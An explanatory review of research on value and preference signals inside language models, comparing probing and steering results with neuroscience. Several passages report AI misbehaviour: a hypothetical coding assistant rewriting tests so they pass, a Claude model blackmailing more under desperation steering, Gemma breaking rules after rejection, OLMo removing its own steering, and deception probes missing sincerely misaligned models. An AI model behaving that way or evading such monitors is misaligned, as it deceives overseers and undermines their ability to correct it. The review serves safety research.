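Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time with c at −0.06 and about 99% of the time with c at +0.06. The test used 150 pairs of tasks, each presented in both orders, and steering worked about equally well when one task was harmful and the other benign. Steering with a random direction at the same strength had no effect. The researchers chose the range of c after seeing some of the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but that choice is very unlikely to explain an effect this large.

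Steering only one of the tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were benign, lowering one task's score made Gemma avoid it, but raising the score made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because Gemma already valued most ordinary tasks highly.

In the monkey OFC, a current excited the cells for both juices, so the experimenters had to rely on range adaptation to shift choices. In Gemma, the researchers could push the two options in opposite directions, which is one reason the effect was much larger.

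The assistant's preference vector also worked under six other personas. On average, it changed how often the model chose the steered task from about 5% to 95%. Steering could make the evil persona choose a benign task, so the vector doesn't simply strengthen obedience to the persona's instructions. Steering also affected whether Gemma refused requests, which is some evidence that the signal influences more than choices between two tasks.

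In the earlier report, steering shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the researchers selected pairs on which Gemma was undecided. They steered at the layer where the probe predicted best, about halfway through the network. In the later experiments, steering worked best at layer 23 and decoding at layer 32, so the choice of layer probably explains much of the improvement. An electrode placed where a decoder is most accurate could likewise miss the place where stimulation has the greatest effect.

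Gilg and colleagues also looked for where the choice forms. They ran the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations from the end of that prompt, and pasted them into the original run. This reversed Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. Pasting into one layer at a time reversed the choice mainly in layers 28 to 34, which come after the layers where steering the tasks had its effect.

The copied activations seem to carry both the position and the identity of the chosen task. In a smaller set of cases, the transplant reversed 84% of choices. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, it reversed only 31%, presumably because only the position was still usable. The sequence resembles the one proposed for the OFC, from offer value cells to chosen juice cells, but the evidence for it in Gemma is still tentative.

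### Accurate decoding and weak steering in Qwen

Qwen's preferences were easier to decode than Gemma's but much harder to change. At the layer where Qwen's probe worked best, its correlation with utility was 0.946. Moving from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering in the normal range changed the probability of choosing the steered task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The researchers tried steering at six layers and, at the best layer for decoding, also tried values of c up to 40 times larger than before, but the change never exceeded 17 points.

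This pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, so it can't rule out a modest effect, but it is strong evidence against an effect like Gemma's. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each piece of text through only some of its many subnetworks. Gilg and colleagues note that steering along a single direction tends to be weaker in such models.

The best direction for decoding can differ from the best one for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how a small Llama model handles conflicting instructions. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases raised the score for the intended behaviour only from 0.13 to 0.16, while steering with an average of four other probes raised it to 0.53.

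One reason is that a probe uses some of its weights to cancel noise. Suppose one unit carries value plus the sum of the noise in 99 other units. The best probe gives the first unit a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of −1, which removes the noise exactly. But if only the first unit influences choice, pushing along the probe's direction is a tenth as effective as an equally large push on that unit alone, because the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1/√100 = 0.1.

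*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used this kind of relationship to predict steering effects for other concepts, including truthfulness. Its formula combined the strongest push that kept side effects within a limit with the cosine between the steering direction and the difference in average activations. In each of six tests, the predicted and measured effects of 14 directions had a correlation between 0.91 and 1.00. A poor angle might therefore explain some of the difference between Gemma and Qwen. But it doesn't easily explain why much larger pushes also failed in Qwen, since a larger push should compensate for a poor angle unless it disrupts the model in other ways.

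Likewise, the weights in a brain decoder that best predict value from a set of neurons may not show which of those neurons an experimenter should stimulate.

### Choices without the preference vector

The researchers then removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations while it chose. If v is the preference vector scaled to length 1, this replaces each list of activations h with

h − (v · h)v

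The result has no component along v, so the original probe would give every task the same score. Yet Gemma's most frequent choice stayed the same for about 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering had its greatest effect.

As a control, the researchers removed random directions in the same way. Gemma then agreed with its original choices only 75% to 96% of the time, a larger disruption than removing the preference vector caused. This is odd, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that the random directions may have overlapped with others that the model was using. They also consider whether one direction out of 5,376 is too little to matter, but the effect of removing random directions counts against this.

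Rats also kept choosing normally between familiar foods after experimenters silenced their OFC. In both cases, other parts of the system may carry enough information to support the choice. Williams concludes that the preference vector is at most part of Gemma's decision mechanism.

Gemma contains other directions that predict its preferences. Gilg and colleagues found them by removing the preference vector from recorded activations, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating the process. Each new direction was orthogonal (at right angles) to the earlier ones, so it could not reuse their signal. The new probes predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as the first, but accuracy on unseen topics fell sharply after the first removal. This suggests that the later probes relied mostly on facts about particular topics.

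The second direction was more informative about personas. Across about 20 prompted characters, its median correlation with their preferences was 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the original vector. A monitor that read only the original vector could therefore miss a change in preferences that appeared mainly along the second. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because value signals appear in many brain areas, and recording from one area doesn't show what the others contribute. Gilg and colleagues note that removing several directions at once would better test whether Gemma needs these signals.

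## Signals of success and failure in language models

A value signal can also track how well an attempt is going, which is different from how much the system wants something. In reinforcement learning, V(s) is the reward an agent can expect from situation s, so it depends on the agent's skill as well as its goal. Suppose a student is good at grammar exercises and bad at poetry, but would much rather write poems. A decoder that tracks her expected success would rank the exercise above the poem, while one that tracks her preferences should rank the poem higher.

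Researchers have found signals of expected success in language models and described them with terms from neuroscience, such as "value neurons" and "common currency". These terms make it easy to mistake the signals for measures of a model's preferences.

### Confidence in the current attempt

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a success signal in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. They used 300 scripted conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activations before the dash from the average activations after it. They call the resulting direction the value axis.

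This direction also affected Qwen's behavior outside the game. When the researchers steered Qwen towards higher value, it interrupted its own reasoning less often on competition mathematics, was more likely to call its answer correct, and wrote fewer comments in its code. Steering towards lower value had the opposite effects.

But when they raised the value of one option in a user's list, Qwen did not pick that option more often. By contrast, the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma could almost completely control similar choices. The comparison is imperfect because their larger Qwen model also barely responded to steering. Still, the value axis clearly affected Qwen3-8B's confidence.

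Training on a preference can still change the success signal. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. That word had the highest reading of the four or five options in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When told to use the favoured word in variable names, some of these copies also commented their code less, as if they had become more confident in it. A rise in the signal may therefore have little to do with the quality of the work.

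### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked which parts of a network carry information about success. They use "neuron" to mean a single number in a layer's list of activations. They define V(s) as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from s, and estimate it with a small neural network as a probe.

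They trained the probe by temporal-difference learning. The reward comes only when the answer is finished, so the prediction error is:

δ = γV(s′) − V(s) during the answer

δ = r − V(s) at the end

Here s′ is the situation after the next step, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose γ is 1 and the probe's estimates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the answer is correct, the errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. If it is wrong, the last error is −0.9. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the sum of the squared errors.

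A probe trained only to predict the final result could rely on fixed features of the question, such as its topic. Temporal-difference learning trains the probe to make estimates that are consistent from step to step. But this method is applied only to the probe, so the probe's success is not evidence that the language model itself learns this way.

The researchers then pruned the probe by removing the neurons whose connecting weights had the smallest total size. The predictions stayed about as accurate with less than 1% of the neurons left, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons. This shows that a few neurons are enough to make the predictions, though the removed neurons may also carry information about success.

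Predictions made before the model had written anything were only moderately good. Across four models and two sets of questions, when a question the model went on to answer correctly was compared with one it got wrong, the first got the higher estimate about 67% of the time. Using question length alone gave 62%. For predictions made by the end of the answer, the figure was mostly above 80%.

The researchers tested whether the model needs these neurons by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. They used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that normally solves 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test. The table covers four early layers.

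| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Neurons that best predict the next word | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% | 61.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 65.8% | 48.2% |

This effect is far larger than the one Gilg and colleagues saw in Gemma, whose choices hardly changed when they removed its preference vector. Removing the value neurons in one layer also reduced accuracy on two other reasoning tests, but had little effect on two tests of factual recall.

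Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. The probe might select different neurons if it were trained on different answers. Some of the selected neurons may also normally have very large activations, so setting them to zero could damage the network regardless of what they encode. The recall tests are evidence against general damage, but a long solution is easier to ruin than a short answer. If damage left each step 95% reliable, a ten-step solution would be right only about 60% of the time.

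A drop in accuracy also does not show that the model uses an estimate of success. A neuron that responds to an equation's complexity could help predict success and also help solve the equation.

The researchers' "dopamine neurons" track changes in the chance of success. They measured these changes by having the model finish a solution many times from the start of a paragraph and many times from its end. If the model reached the right answer in 30% of the first set and 80% of the second, the paragraph's prediction error was +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, and it again needed only a small share of neurons.

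This probe improved solutions when it was used to choose each paragraph from four candidates written by the model. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. The neurons resemble dopamine cells in what they track, but nobody has shown that they serve the same function. Dopamine helps change the connections between brain cells, whereas the language model's weights stay fixed while it answers.

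### When probabilities carry relative values

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a capable model might contain information about value. It comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for getting good results. The best policy under this objective satisfies:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action. V(s) is the value of the situation, including the bonus for variety, and τ sets how much the training encourages variety. If we write the equation for two actions, a and b, and subtract, V(s) disappears:

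log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / τ

The probabilities therefore encode differences in value. The earlier learner's four actions yielded 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, but its final weights revealed little of this. With τ = 1, the ideal policy under the new objective would choose the actions about 5%, 15%, 40% and 40% of the time. The fourth action is 7.4 times as likely as the first, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so the fourth must yield two drops more.

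We still can't tell that it pays three times as much, because payoffs of 11, 12, 13 and 13 would produce the same probabilities. If we don't know τ, we can't even tell that the difference is two drops. We can only tell that the first and third actions differ in payoff by twice as much as the first and second.

This depends on the training objective and on how close training comes to the ideal policy. Training only to maximise reward gives an agent no incentive to keep choosing the worse actions at informative rates. Xu and colleagues offer the equation as motivation for their search, not as proof that real models contain value neurons.

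Developers often train language models with a related objective, which penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case:

log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s) = r(a)/β − constant

Here π₀ is the model before this training, r(a) is the reward for reply a, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose training raises the probability of one reply from 10% to 40% and leaves another at 20%. The first reply's reward must be 1.39β higher than the second's, since the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Someone who looked only at the trained model would see that the first reply is twice as likely as the second and estimate a difference of 0.69β, half the actual one.

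Xu and colleagues scored candidate paragraphs by this change in log probability. Accuracy averaged 63.5%, worse than picking at random, so the formula may be unreliable for individual steps in models trained under ordinary conditions.

Even when these equations hold, they describe output probabilities, which a tester can measure without looking inside the network. They don't imply that the network has a separate value signal. The values they recover come from the training reward, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

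### A maze made of emoji

Most training rewards behaviour that people already consider good, which makes it hard to separate the effect of reward from the meaning of the task. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) therefore trained models in a maze of emoji, such as a ruler and a receipt, that had no obvious good or bad associations. One emoji brought a reward, another a punishment, and the third a very small penalty. The models read which emoji lay in each direction and replied with north, south, east or west.

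After training, the researchers averaged the activations from runs that ended on the punished emoji and subtracted the average for all other runs. They did the same for the rewarded emoji. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The subtraction alone would have made them exact opposites if there had been only two kinds of run, but some runs ended on the neutral emoji. If the three averages had been equally far apart, the cosine of the angle between the vectors would have been −0.5, compared with −1 for exact opposites.

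The vectors also affected tasks unrelated to the maze. Adding the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests and doubt their answers. It could also get them stuck repeatedly retracting sound reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

The same vectors worked on models that had never been trained in the maze. Training had apparently connected the emoji to a direction that already existed. Most of the effects also remained when the researchers trained models on the maze with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples, so these effects are not specific to reinforcement learning.

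Han and colleagues call this direction a functional welfare axis because it seems to track whether things are going well or badly for the model, judged by its own goals. They don't claim that the model experiences anything. They compare the axis to the common currency that Levy and Glimcher described in the brain, and its effects on such different tasks give the comparison some support.

### One axis for what is good and what is true

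In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked a Qwen model whether it supported or opposed statements on subjects such as abortion, then found the direction along which its activations varied most. In one middle layer, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and its correlation with the model's answers was 0.89.

The researchers derived another axis from true and false claims about the order of letters in the alphabet. Readings of the same activations along the two axes had a correlation of 0.995. In all eight models they tested, steering along the axis from the value statements changed the models' judgements about values and about the tone of news headlines.

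The steering also changed the models' reasoning. When the Qwen model was steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it claimed that I comes before H. A model's explanation can therefore follow from its judgement, so the explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached that judgement.

But the axis may represent agreement more than worth. The researchers recorded activations just before the model supported or opposed a statement, and in smaller models the axis matched the model's own answers better than it matched the truth. Steering affected choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". A common currency should be able to rank two fruits, but this test can't show that the model lacks one, because applying the same push to both fruits shouldn't favour either.

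### A hidden state that changes a later choice

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) attached a good or bad state to one option and tested whether the model later chose it. Their design resembles conditioned place preference, in which an animal returns to a place where something good happened to it. They built a steering vector from passages about states such as contentment and distress. A model then wrote six short passages about each of two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2.

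Once the text was finished, the researchers ran it through the model again and steered only while the model processed the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone to continue in. The visible text was the same in every condition, and only the key-value cache, which stores results of the model's earlier computations, differed.

Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. Stronger steering had larger effects. The effect was robust in five of seven models. In those five, the effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid, so the steering had not merely made one name more noticeable.

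Berg and Kaiser then compared four stages in the training of OLMo-2-32B, an open model. Hidden valence had almost no effect on choices in the base model and only a small effect after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The valence direction barely changed between stages. As in the maze, training seems to have connected an existing direction to behaviour.

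It is less clear whose preference this is. When the passages described a visit by someone called Maya, steering them affected the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. Steering also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had never visited either zone, would choose. The model seems to treat the hidden state as a fact about the zone that would matter to anyone.

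OLMo also had some tendency to escape negative steering. Given a tool that removed an unexplained "adjustment", it used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with about 7% under steering in random directions. It did not reliably seek out positive steering.

### What a common currency would require

Williams uses Sripada's distinctions to test these comparisons with the brain. A signal counts as a mechanistic common currency only if it puts different kinds of things on one scale and the system uses it either to choose between options or to update what guides its later choices.

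In Williams's assessment, Han and colleagues have not shown that the model uses a value signal either to learn or to choose between moves. During maze training, the reward came from outside the model and changed its weights directly, so the model did not have to represent it. A model could still use such a signal to learn within a conversation, but the experiments don't show this. Han and colleagues also report no separate values for the different moves, and they took their vectors from the end of a run, when the outcome was already decided.

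Williams suggests one way the axis could guide a choice. The model might choose only between continuing with its current approach and switching, and it might switch when the signal falls below some threshold. This would explain the backtracking, but the idea needs more evidence. The signal would also be a very limited currency, since it couldn't rank the approaches the model might switch to.

Williams finds some support for a currency in Ren and colleagues' probes, and the strongest evidence in experiments where Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices.

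The same requirements apply to the other experiments:

| Study | What the signal tracks | Does changing it shift choices between options? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Chance of a correct answer | Not tested |
| Jiang and colleagues | Confidence in the current attempt | No |
| Han and colleagues | How well a task is going | Not shown |
| Lu and colleagues | Approval or agreement | Only when one word is positive and the other negative |
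| Berg and Kaiser | A good or bad state attached to a zone | Yes, in five of seven models |
| Gilg and colleagues | Preference between tasks | Strongly in Gemma, weakly in Qwen |

Berg and Kaiser's signal is closer to a currency for choosing than the success signals in the other studies, because it belongs to one option and changes whether the model picks it. But the options were all zones, and the experimenters set the difference in value between them. A stronger test would be whether the model accepts a longer or duller task to reach the better zone, as monkeys gave up juice to see pictures.

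### A healthy signal with the wrong goal

Suppose developers ask a coding assistant to repair a program, but training has given it the goal of making the program's tests pass. It has a 40% chance of finding a real repair and a 95% chance of getting away with rewriting the tests. If its success signal tracks the goal it actually has, the signal will rise from 0.40 to 0.95 when it decides to cheat. The higher reading would be accurate, because cheating is more likely to achieve that goal. An honest assistant working on the same repair would have a reading of 0.40 and appear to be doing worse.

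In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) likewise separate how well a model is doing from what it is pursuing. They think developers should monitor how well it is doing because a model with acceptable goals may behave badly when things go wrong. They cite an experiment in which steering a Claude model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. In their own experiments, Gemma 3 27B was more likely to break rules after they had repeatedly rejected its answers. A low reading may therefore be a useful warning, but a high one is little evidence that the model's goal is good.

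A success signal could still help identify a goal if researchers compared its readings across outcomes. In the example, they could show the assistant one transcript in which it rewrites the tests and another in which it admits that it can't repair the program. A higher reading for the first would be concerning. The word experiment by Jiang and colleagues gives this idea some support, because training a model to pick a word made the signal more likely to favour that word. They suggest testing whether models trained to misbehave also assign higher value to misbehaviour.

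Such a test would need a probe that tracks the model's own goal. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on answers marked right or wrong, so it may have learned to predict the marks. On an ordinary mathematics problem, a model whose goal is to be correct and a model whose only goal is good marks both succeed by giving the right answer. Researchers can tell which kind of success a probe tracks only by testing it on answers that meet one goal but not the other, such as a wrong answer that gets good marks.

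## Whether a reading of a language model's values holds in a new context

Researchers fit a preference probe to a model's choices, so the probe's labels are only as stable as those choices. If the model chooses differently when writing a news article than when answering a bare question, a probe trained on bare questions could predict its choices there perfectly and still mislead us about its preferences when it writes the article.

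### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

Filip Trhlik and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model faced the same choices in five contexts: a neutral question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The models could write a few hundred words of reasoning before picking an option. The researchers collected over 1.2 million choices.

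One experiment used 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a particular region, receiving $1 million or saving 100 elephants. The researchers fitted a separate utility scale for each context, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and set "no change" to zero.

Outcomes stayed in roughly the same order across contexts. The average rank correlation between contexts was 0.96, and an outcome typically moved by only two or three places out of 50. For a single pair of contexts, an average of 21.9% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount. The share that changed in at least one pair was higher, at 60.8%, because the five contexts make ten pairs and each outcome had ten chances to change. World events such as nuclear war were the most stable category. Animals, human lives and the model's own interests were among the least stable, and safety researchers care a lot about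 the last two.

The exchange rate between two outcomes, which is the ratio of their utilities, varied more across contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest.

Suppose preventing one death is worth 1.5 times as much as saving 100 elephants when a model writes a school essay, and 3.7 times as much when it writes a Reddit post. Preventing the death ranks first in both contexts. Now suppose the choice is between preventing one death and saving 200 elephants, which is worth twice as much as saving 100. The model would save the elephants in the essay (2 against 1.5) but prevent the death in the Reddit post (3.7 against 2). A probe that had learned the ratio from the essay would predict the wrong choice in the Reddit post.

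The 2.47 figure probably overstates the instability, because random error alone would make the largest of five estimates bigger than the smallest. The ratios also depend on the score for "no change", which serves as the zero point. If preventing a death scores 3, a million dollars scores 2 and "no change" scores 1, then preventing a death is worth twice as much as a million dollars. If only the "no change" score rises, to 1.5, the ratio becomes 3. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55-fold.

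Earlier robustness tests missed this variation because they mostly changed the wording and left the task itself the same. Trhlik and colleagues note that the utilities in Mazeika's experiments stayed stable across translation into seven languages, new labels for the options and unrelated text before the question. These changes resemble swapping the two juices between the left and right of the monkey's screen. That check is useful, but cells that respond the same way after the swap still rescale their responses when the range of offers changes.

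A second experiment compared the two kinds of change. The models chose between 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, a new context significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), while rewording did so in 3 of 30 (10%). Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, did so in 8 of 150 (5%), about as many as chance would produce.

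None of this proves that the models' preferences changed. Someone ghostwriting a Reddit post may pick the option Reddit's readers would like, and a model may do something similar. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a shift in preference from a shift in what the model infers the user expects. Either way, there was no obvious baseline on which to train a probe, because the neutral question that most preference experiments use produced the second most unusual utility rankings, behind the Reddit post.

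### When a model can answer "it depends"

Most experiments on model preferences require a choice between two options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when models can decline to choose. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more in the abstract. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which such values conflicted, and compared the two resulting rankings of 16 values.

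The correlation between Llama-3.1-405B's rankings was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers. The rise makes sense if many of the forced answers were near ties. With random sampling switched off, a 51% preference looked the same as a 99% preference, so arbitrary answers to close questions could distort the ranking.

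Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation close to zero, or below it, for many models. This result is harder to interpret because some models answered neutrally almost every time, so their rankings rested on few choices and could easily correlate poorly with anything.

Forced choices assign a utility to every option, including options between which the model has no settled preference. A probe may then reproduce those utilities accurately in the forced-choice format but fail when the model is free to abstain. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This did not reliably make its choices match the ranking, and for Claude models it made the match worse.

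### Testing the choices against the axioms of utility

Economists have more formal tests of whether a stable utility could explain a set of choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) applied six of these tests to twelve models that chose between investment portfolios with stated expected returns and levels of risk.

A language model gives each possible answer a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. For answers A and B,

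log(P(A) / P(B)) = (u(A) − u(B)) / τ

where u is the score and τ is the temperature. This has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, except that economists have to estimate u from many decisions, while anyone with access to an open model can read it directly. For closed models, the researchers mostly relied on repeated choices.

| Condition | What it requires | Scores across models (1 is perfect) |
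|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Prefer a portfolio with more return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefer A to C after preferring A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Completeness | Answer with one of the options | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
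| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse option C appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models failed the reflexivity test because they favoured an answer for its position or label. Asking with the answers in both orders largely corrects this. The last condition is a more serious problem. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, enough to raise the chance of choosing A from 50% to 94%. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a change from 50% to only 54%.

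Gemma 4 isn't necessarily less stable than Llama, though. One extra percentage point of return changes Gemma 4's log odds by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.039, so a smaller shift can have a larger effect on Gemma 4's odds. By a rough calculation, the irrelevant option shifted the comparison by the equivalent of about 2 percentage points of return in Gemma 4 and about 4 in Llama.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. Divisive normalisation would have a similar effect in a brain, since adding a third option would shrink the difference between the responses to the first two without reversing it. So perfect transitivity, which several of the models showed, is little reason to trust the distances between a probe's readings.

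### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The activations can change more drastically than this. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed, so that it classified false answers as true. The readings of a second probe, for ethical and unethical answers, also reversed.

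Perhaps the first probe had only learned to detect the answer that the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore fitted a new one on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so that it had to track truth in both. They tested it by replaying two conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which an AI discussed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Their measure was

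margin = Σ (reading of the true answer − reading of the false answer)

with the sum taken over a set of questions. If the true answer to one question reads +2 and the false answer −2, that question adds 4 to the margin. If the readings swap, it adds −4.

The margin stayed positive for general science questions throughout both conversations but turned negative for questions about the topic under discussion. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about the chakras conversation, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

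This is a worse problem for a fixed probe than range adaptation is for a brain decoder, because even the ranking within a context was backwards. It would also be hard to notice, because the probe would work normally if an experimenter checked it mid-conversation with standard questions. The same steering intervention could also have opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation.

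Lampinen and colleagues think the representations change with the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the readings alternated with the speaker. Science-fiction stories clearly labelled as fiction affected the readings much less. If this explanation is right, the direction may have been mislabelled as truth when it consistently represented something like "what this character treats as true".

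The same mistake is possible with values. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector comes from the same Gemma model, and its readings already change with the persona. A long conversation could plausibly reverse some of them without any instruction to play a new character. But the evidence on conversations is limited. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few, found little change in a small version of Gemma, and took their readings after the answer was in the text, so they could not show that the model had used the signal to choose that answer.

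### A wrong value that no training choice reveals

In these experiments, a tester can find the failure by comparing the probe's reading with the model's behavior in the new context. A wrong value that has not yet changed any choice is harder to find. In the earlier example, flattery scores 7 instead of the intended 4 but still loses to an honest reply at 10, so the flawed assistant and a sound one make the same choices in training. Any difference between the probe's readings of the two must then come from their activations.

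Whether it does depends on how the flawed assistant represents the extra appeal of flattery. Suppose its activations include x₁, a general signal for how good a reply is, and x₂, which is active only for flattery. The probe computes

reading = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If no training example involved flattery, x₂ was always zero and the data contain no information about w₂. Ridge regression penalises large weights, so it sets w₂ to zero. Suppose it also sets w₁ to 1.

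| Where the extra 3 points are | x₁ | x₂ | Value that guides the choice | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the general signal | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| In a separate signal | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

In the first case, the probe finds the error although it was never trained on flattery. In the second, it gives the reading the developers hoped for. Adding flattering replies to the training data could even make things worse. The choices show only that such a reply is worth less than 10, so if the researchers' fitting method happened to label it 4, the probe would learn to output 4 regardless of the general signal.

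The results of Gilg and colleagues give some reason to think that the signal already responds to options the model has not had to choose between, since their probes worked on unseen topics and followed preferences that a prompt had just created. The researchers also refitted the Gemma probe five times, each time leaving out one source of tasks. Leaving out the main set of harmful requests barely changed the probe's direction (its cosine similarity with the original was 0.96), although the other sources may have contained some harmful requests too. The largest change came from leaving out a set of everyday instructions, which lowered the cosine similarity to 0.71.

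The fine-tuned sadist is a reason for pessimism, because the assistant's probe could not read its preferences at all. Like those preferences, a value error produced by training would be in the model's weights rather than created by a prompt. But turning an assistant into a sadist is a much larger change than making it slightly too fond of flattery, and a small change might leave the original direction usable.

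A probe's failure to find a signal is weak evidence that the signal is absent. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, point out that probing the wrong layer or word can make a signal look absent. In their experiments on models navigating simple grids, probes at well-chosen places in the text were up to 25 percentage points more accurate than probes at random places.

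Output scores can sometimes reveal a difference that choices do not. Buchanan and Foster summarise a portfolio's value as

V = m − β(s² + m²)

where m is the expected return in per cent, s is the standard deviation of the return, and β measures aversion to risk. Suppose one model is nearly indifferent to risk (β = 0.0001) and another is cautious (β = 0.0045). Portfolio A returns 12% with s = 10, and portfolio B returns 5% with s = 30. Both models choose A. If B's risk rises to s = 40, both still choose A. But A's lead over B grows by 1% in the first model (from 7.07 to 7.14) and by 31% in the cautious one (from 10.06 to 13.21). Scores that reflected the size of the lead would distinguish the two models, although their choices were identical.

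This requires the scores to be meaningful even when one answer is almost certain, and it requires the tester to have thought of varying the risk or, in the assistant's case, the amount of flattery. An irrelevant third option can also change the scores.

### Deception probes and sincerely held values

Another approach is to look for signs that a model is lying, whatever its values are. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as good and what it does. A model that sincerely treats harmful behaviour as good has no such conflict, so these probes can miss it.

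Haralambiev trained two versions of small models to behave in the same harmful way in one narrow situation. One version learned only the behaviour, while the other also learned reasons that presented it as protecting the user. Probes caught the first version in at least 96% of cases but could hardly distinguish the second from an ordinary model.

The probes were not very precise. In the middle layers, one of them flagged the unmodified model 33% of the time and the model with reasons 21% of the time. But when the model with reasons processed a justification written by someone else, the probe flagged it every time. The result therefore depends on the model's exact wording, so it is less clear that sincere belief explains it. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the rule governing its misbehavior is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function,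 but does not show that training produces such rules.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a more recent paper, reports that probes can catch ordinary deception that a model never puts into words. In one test, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to give a different answer. This result doesn't conflict with Haralambiev's argument, because these models had a belief that contradicted their answer.

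A preference probe doesn't depend on such a contradiction. A reading of 7 would reveal that the assistant overvalues flattery even when its reply is honest. A deception probe that finds nothing is therefore little evidence about a model's values, and Haralambiev's result is not evidence that preference probes would fail in the same way.

### Recovering values that researchers planted

Hayden and Niv's neuroeconomic relativity problem is that researchers have no independent standard for checking a value reading. With artificial networks, they can partly avoid this problem by training a known preference into a model and then trying to recover it.

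Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one towards each attitude to risk in the portfolio example. On portfolios the models had not seen, the recovered values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456, close to the targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. This is a good check on their method, but an easy one, because they knew which attribute to vary and read the result from the output scores without looking for a value signal deeper in the network.

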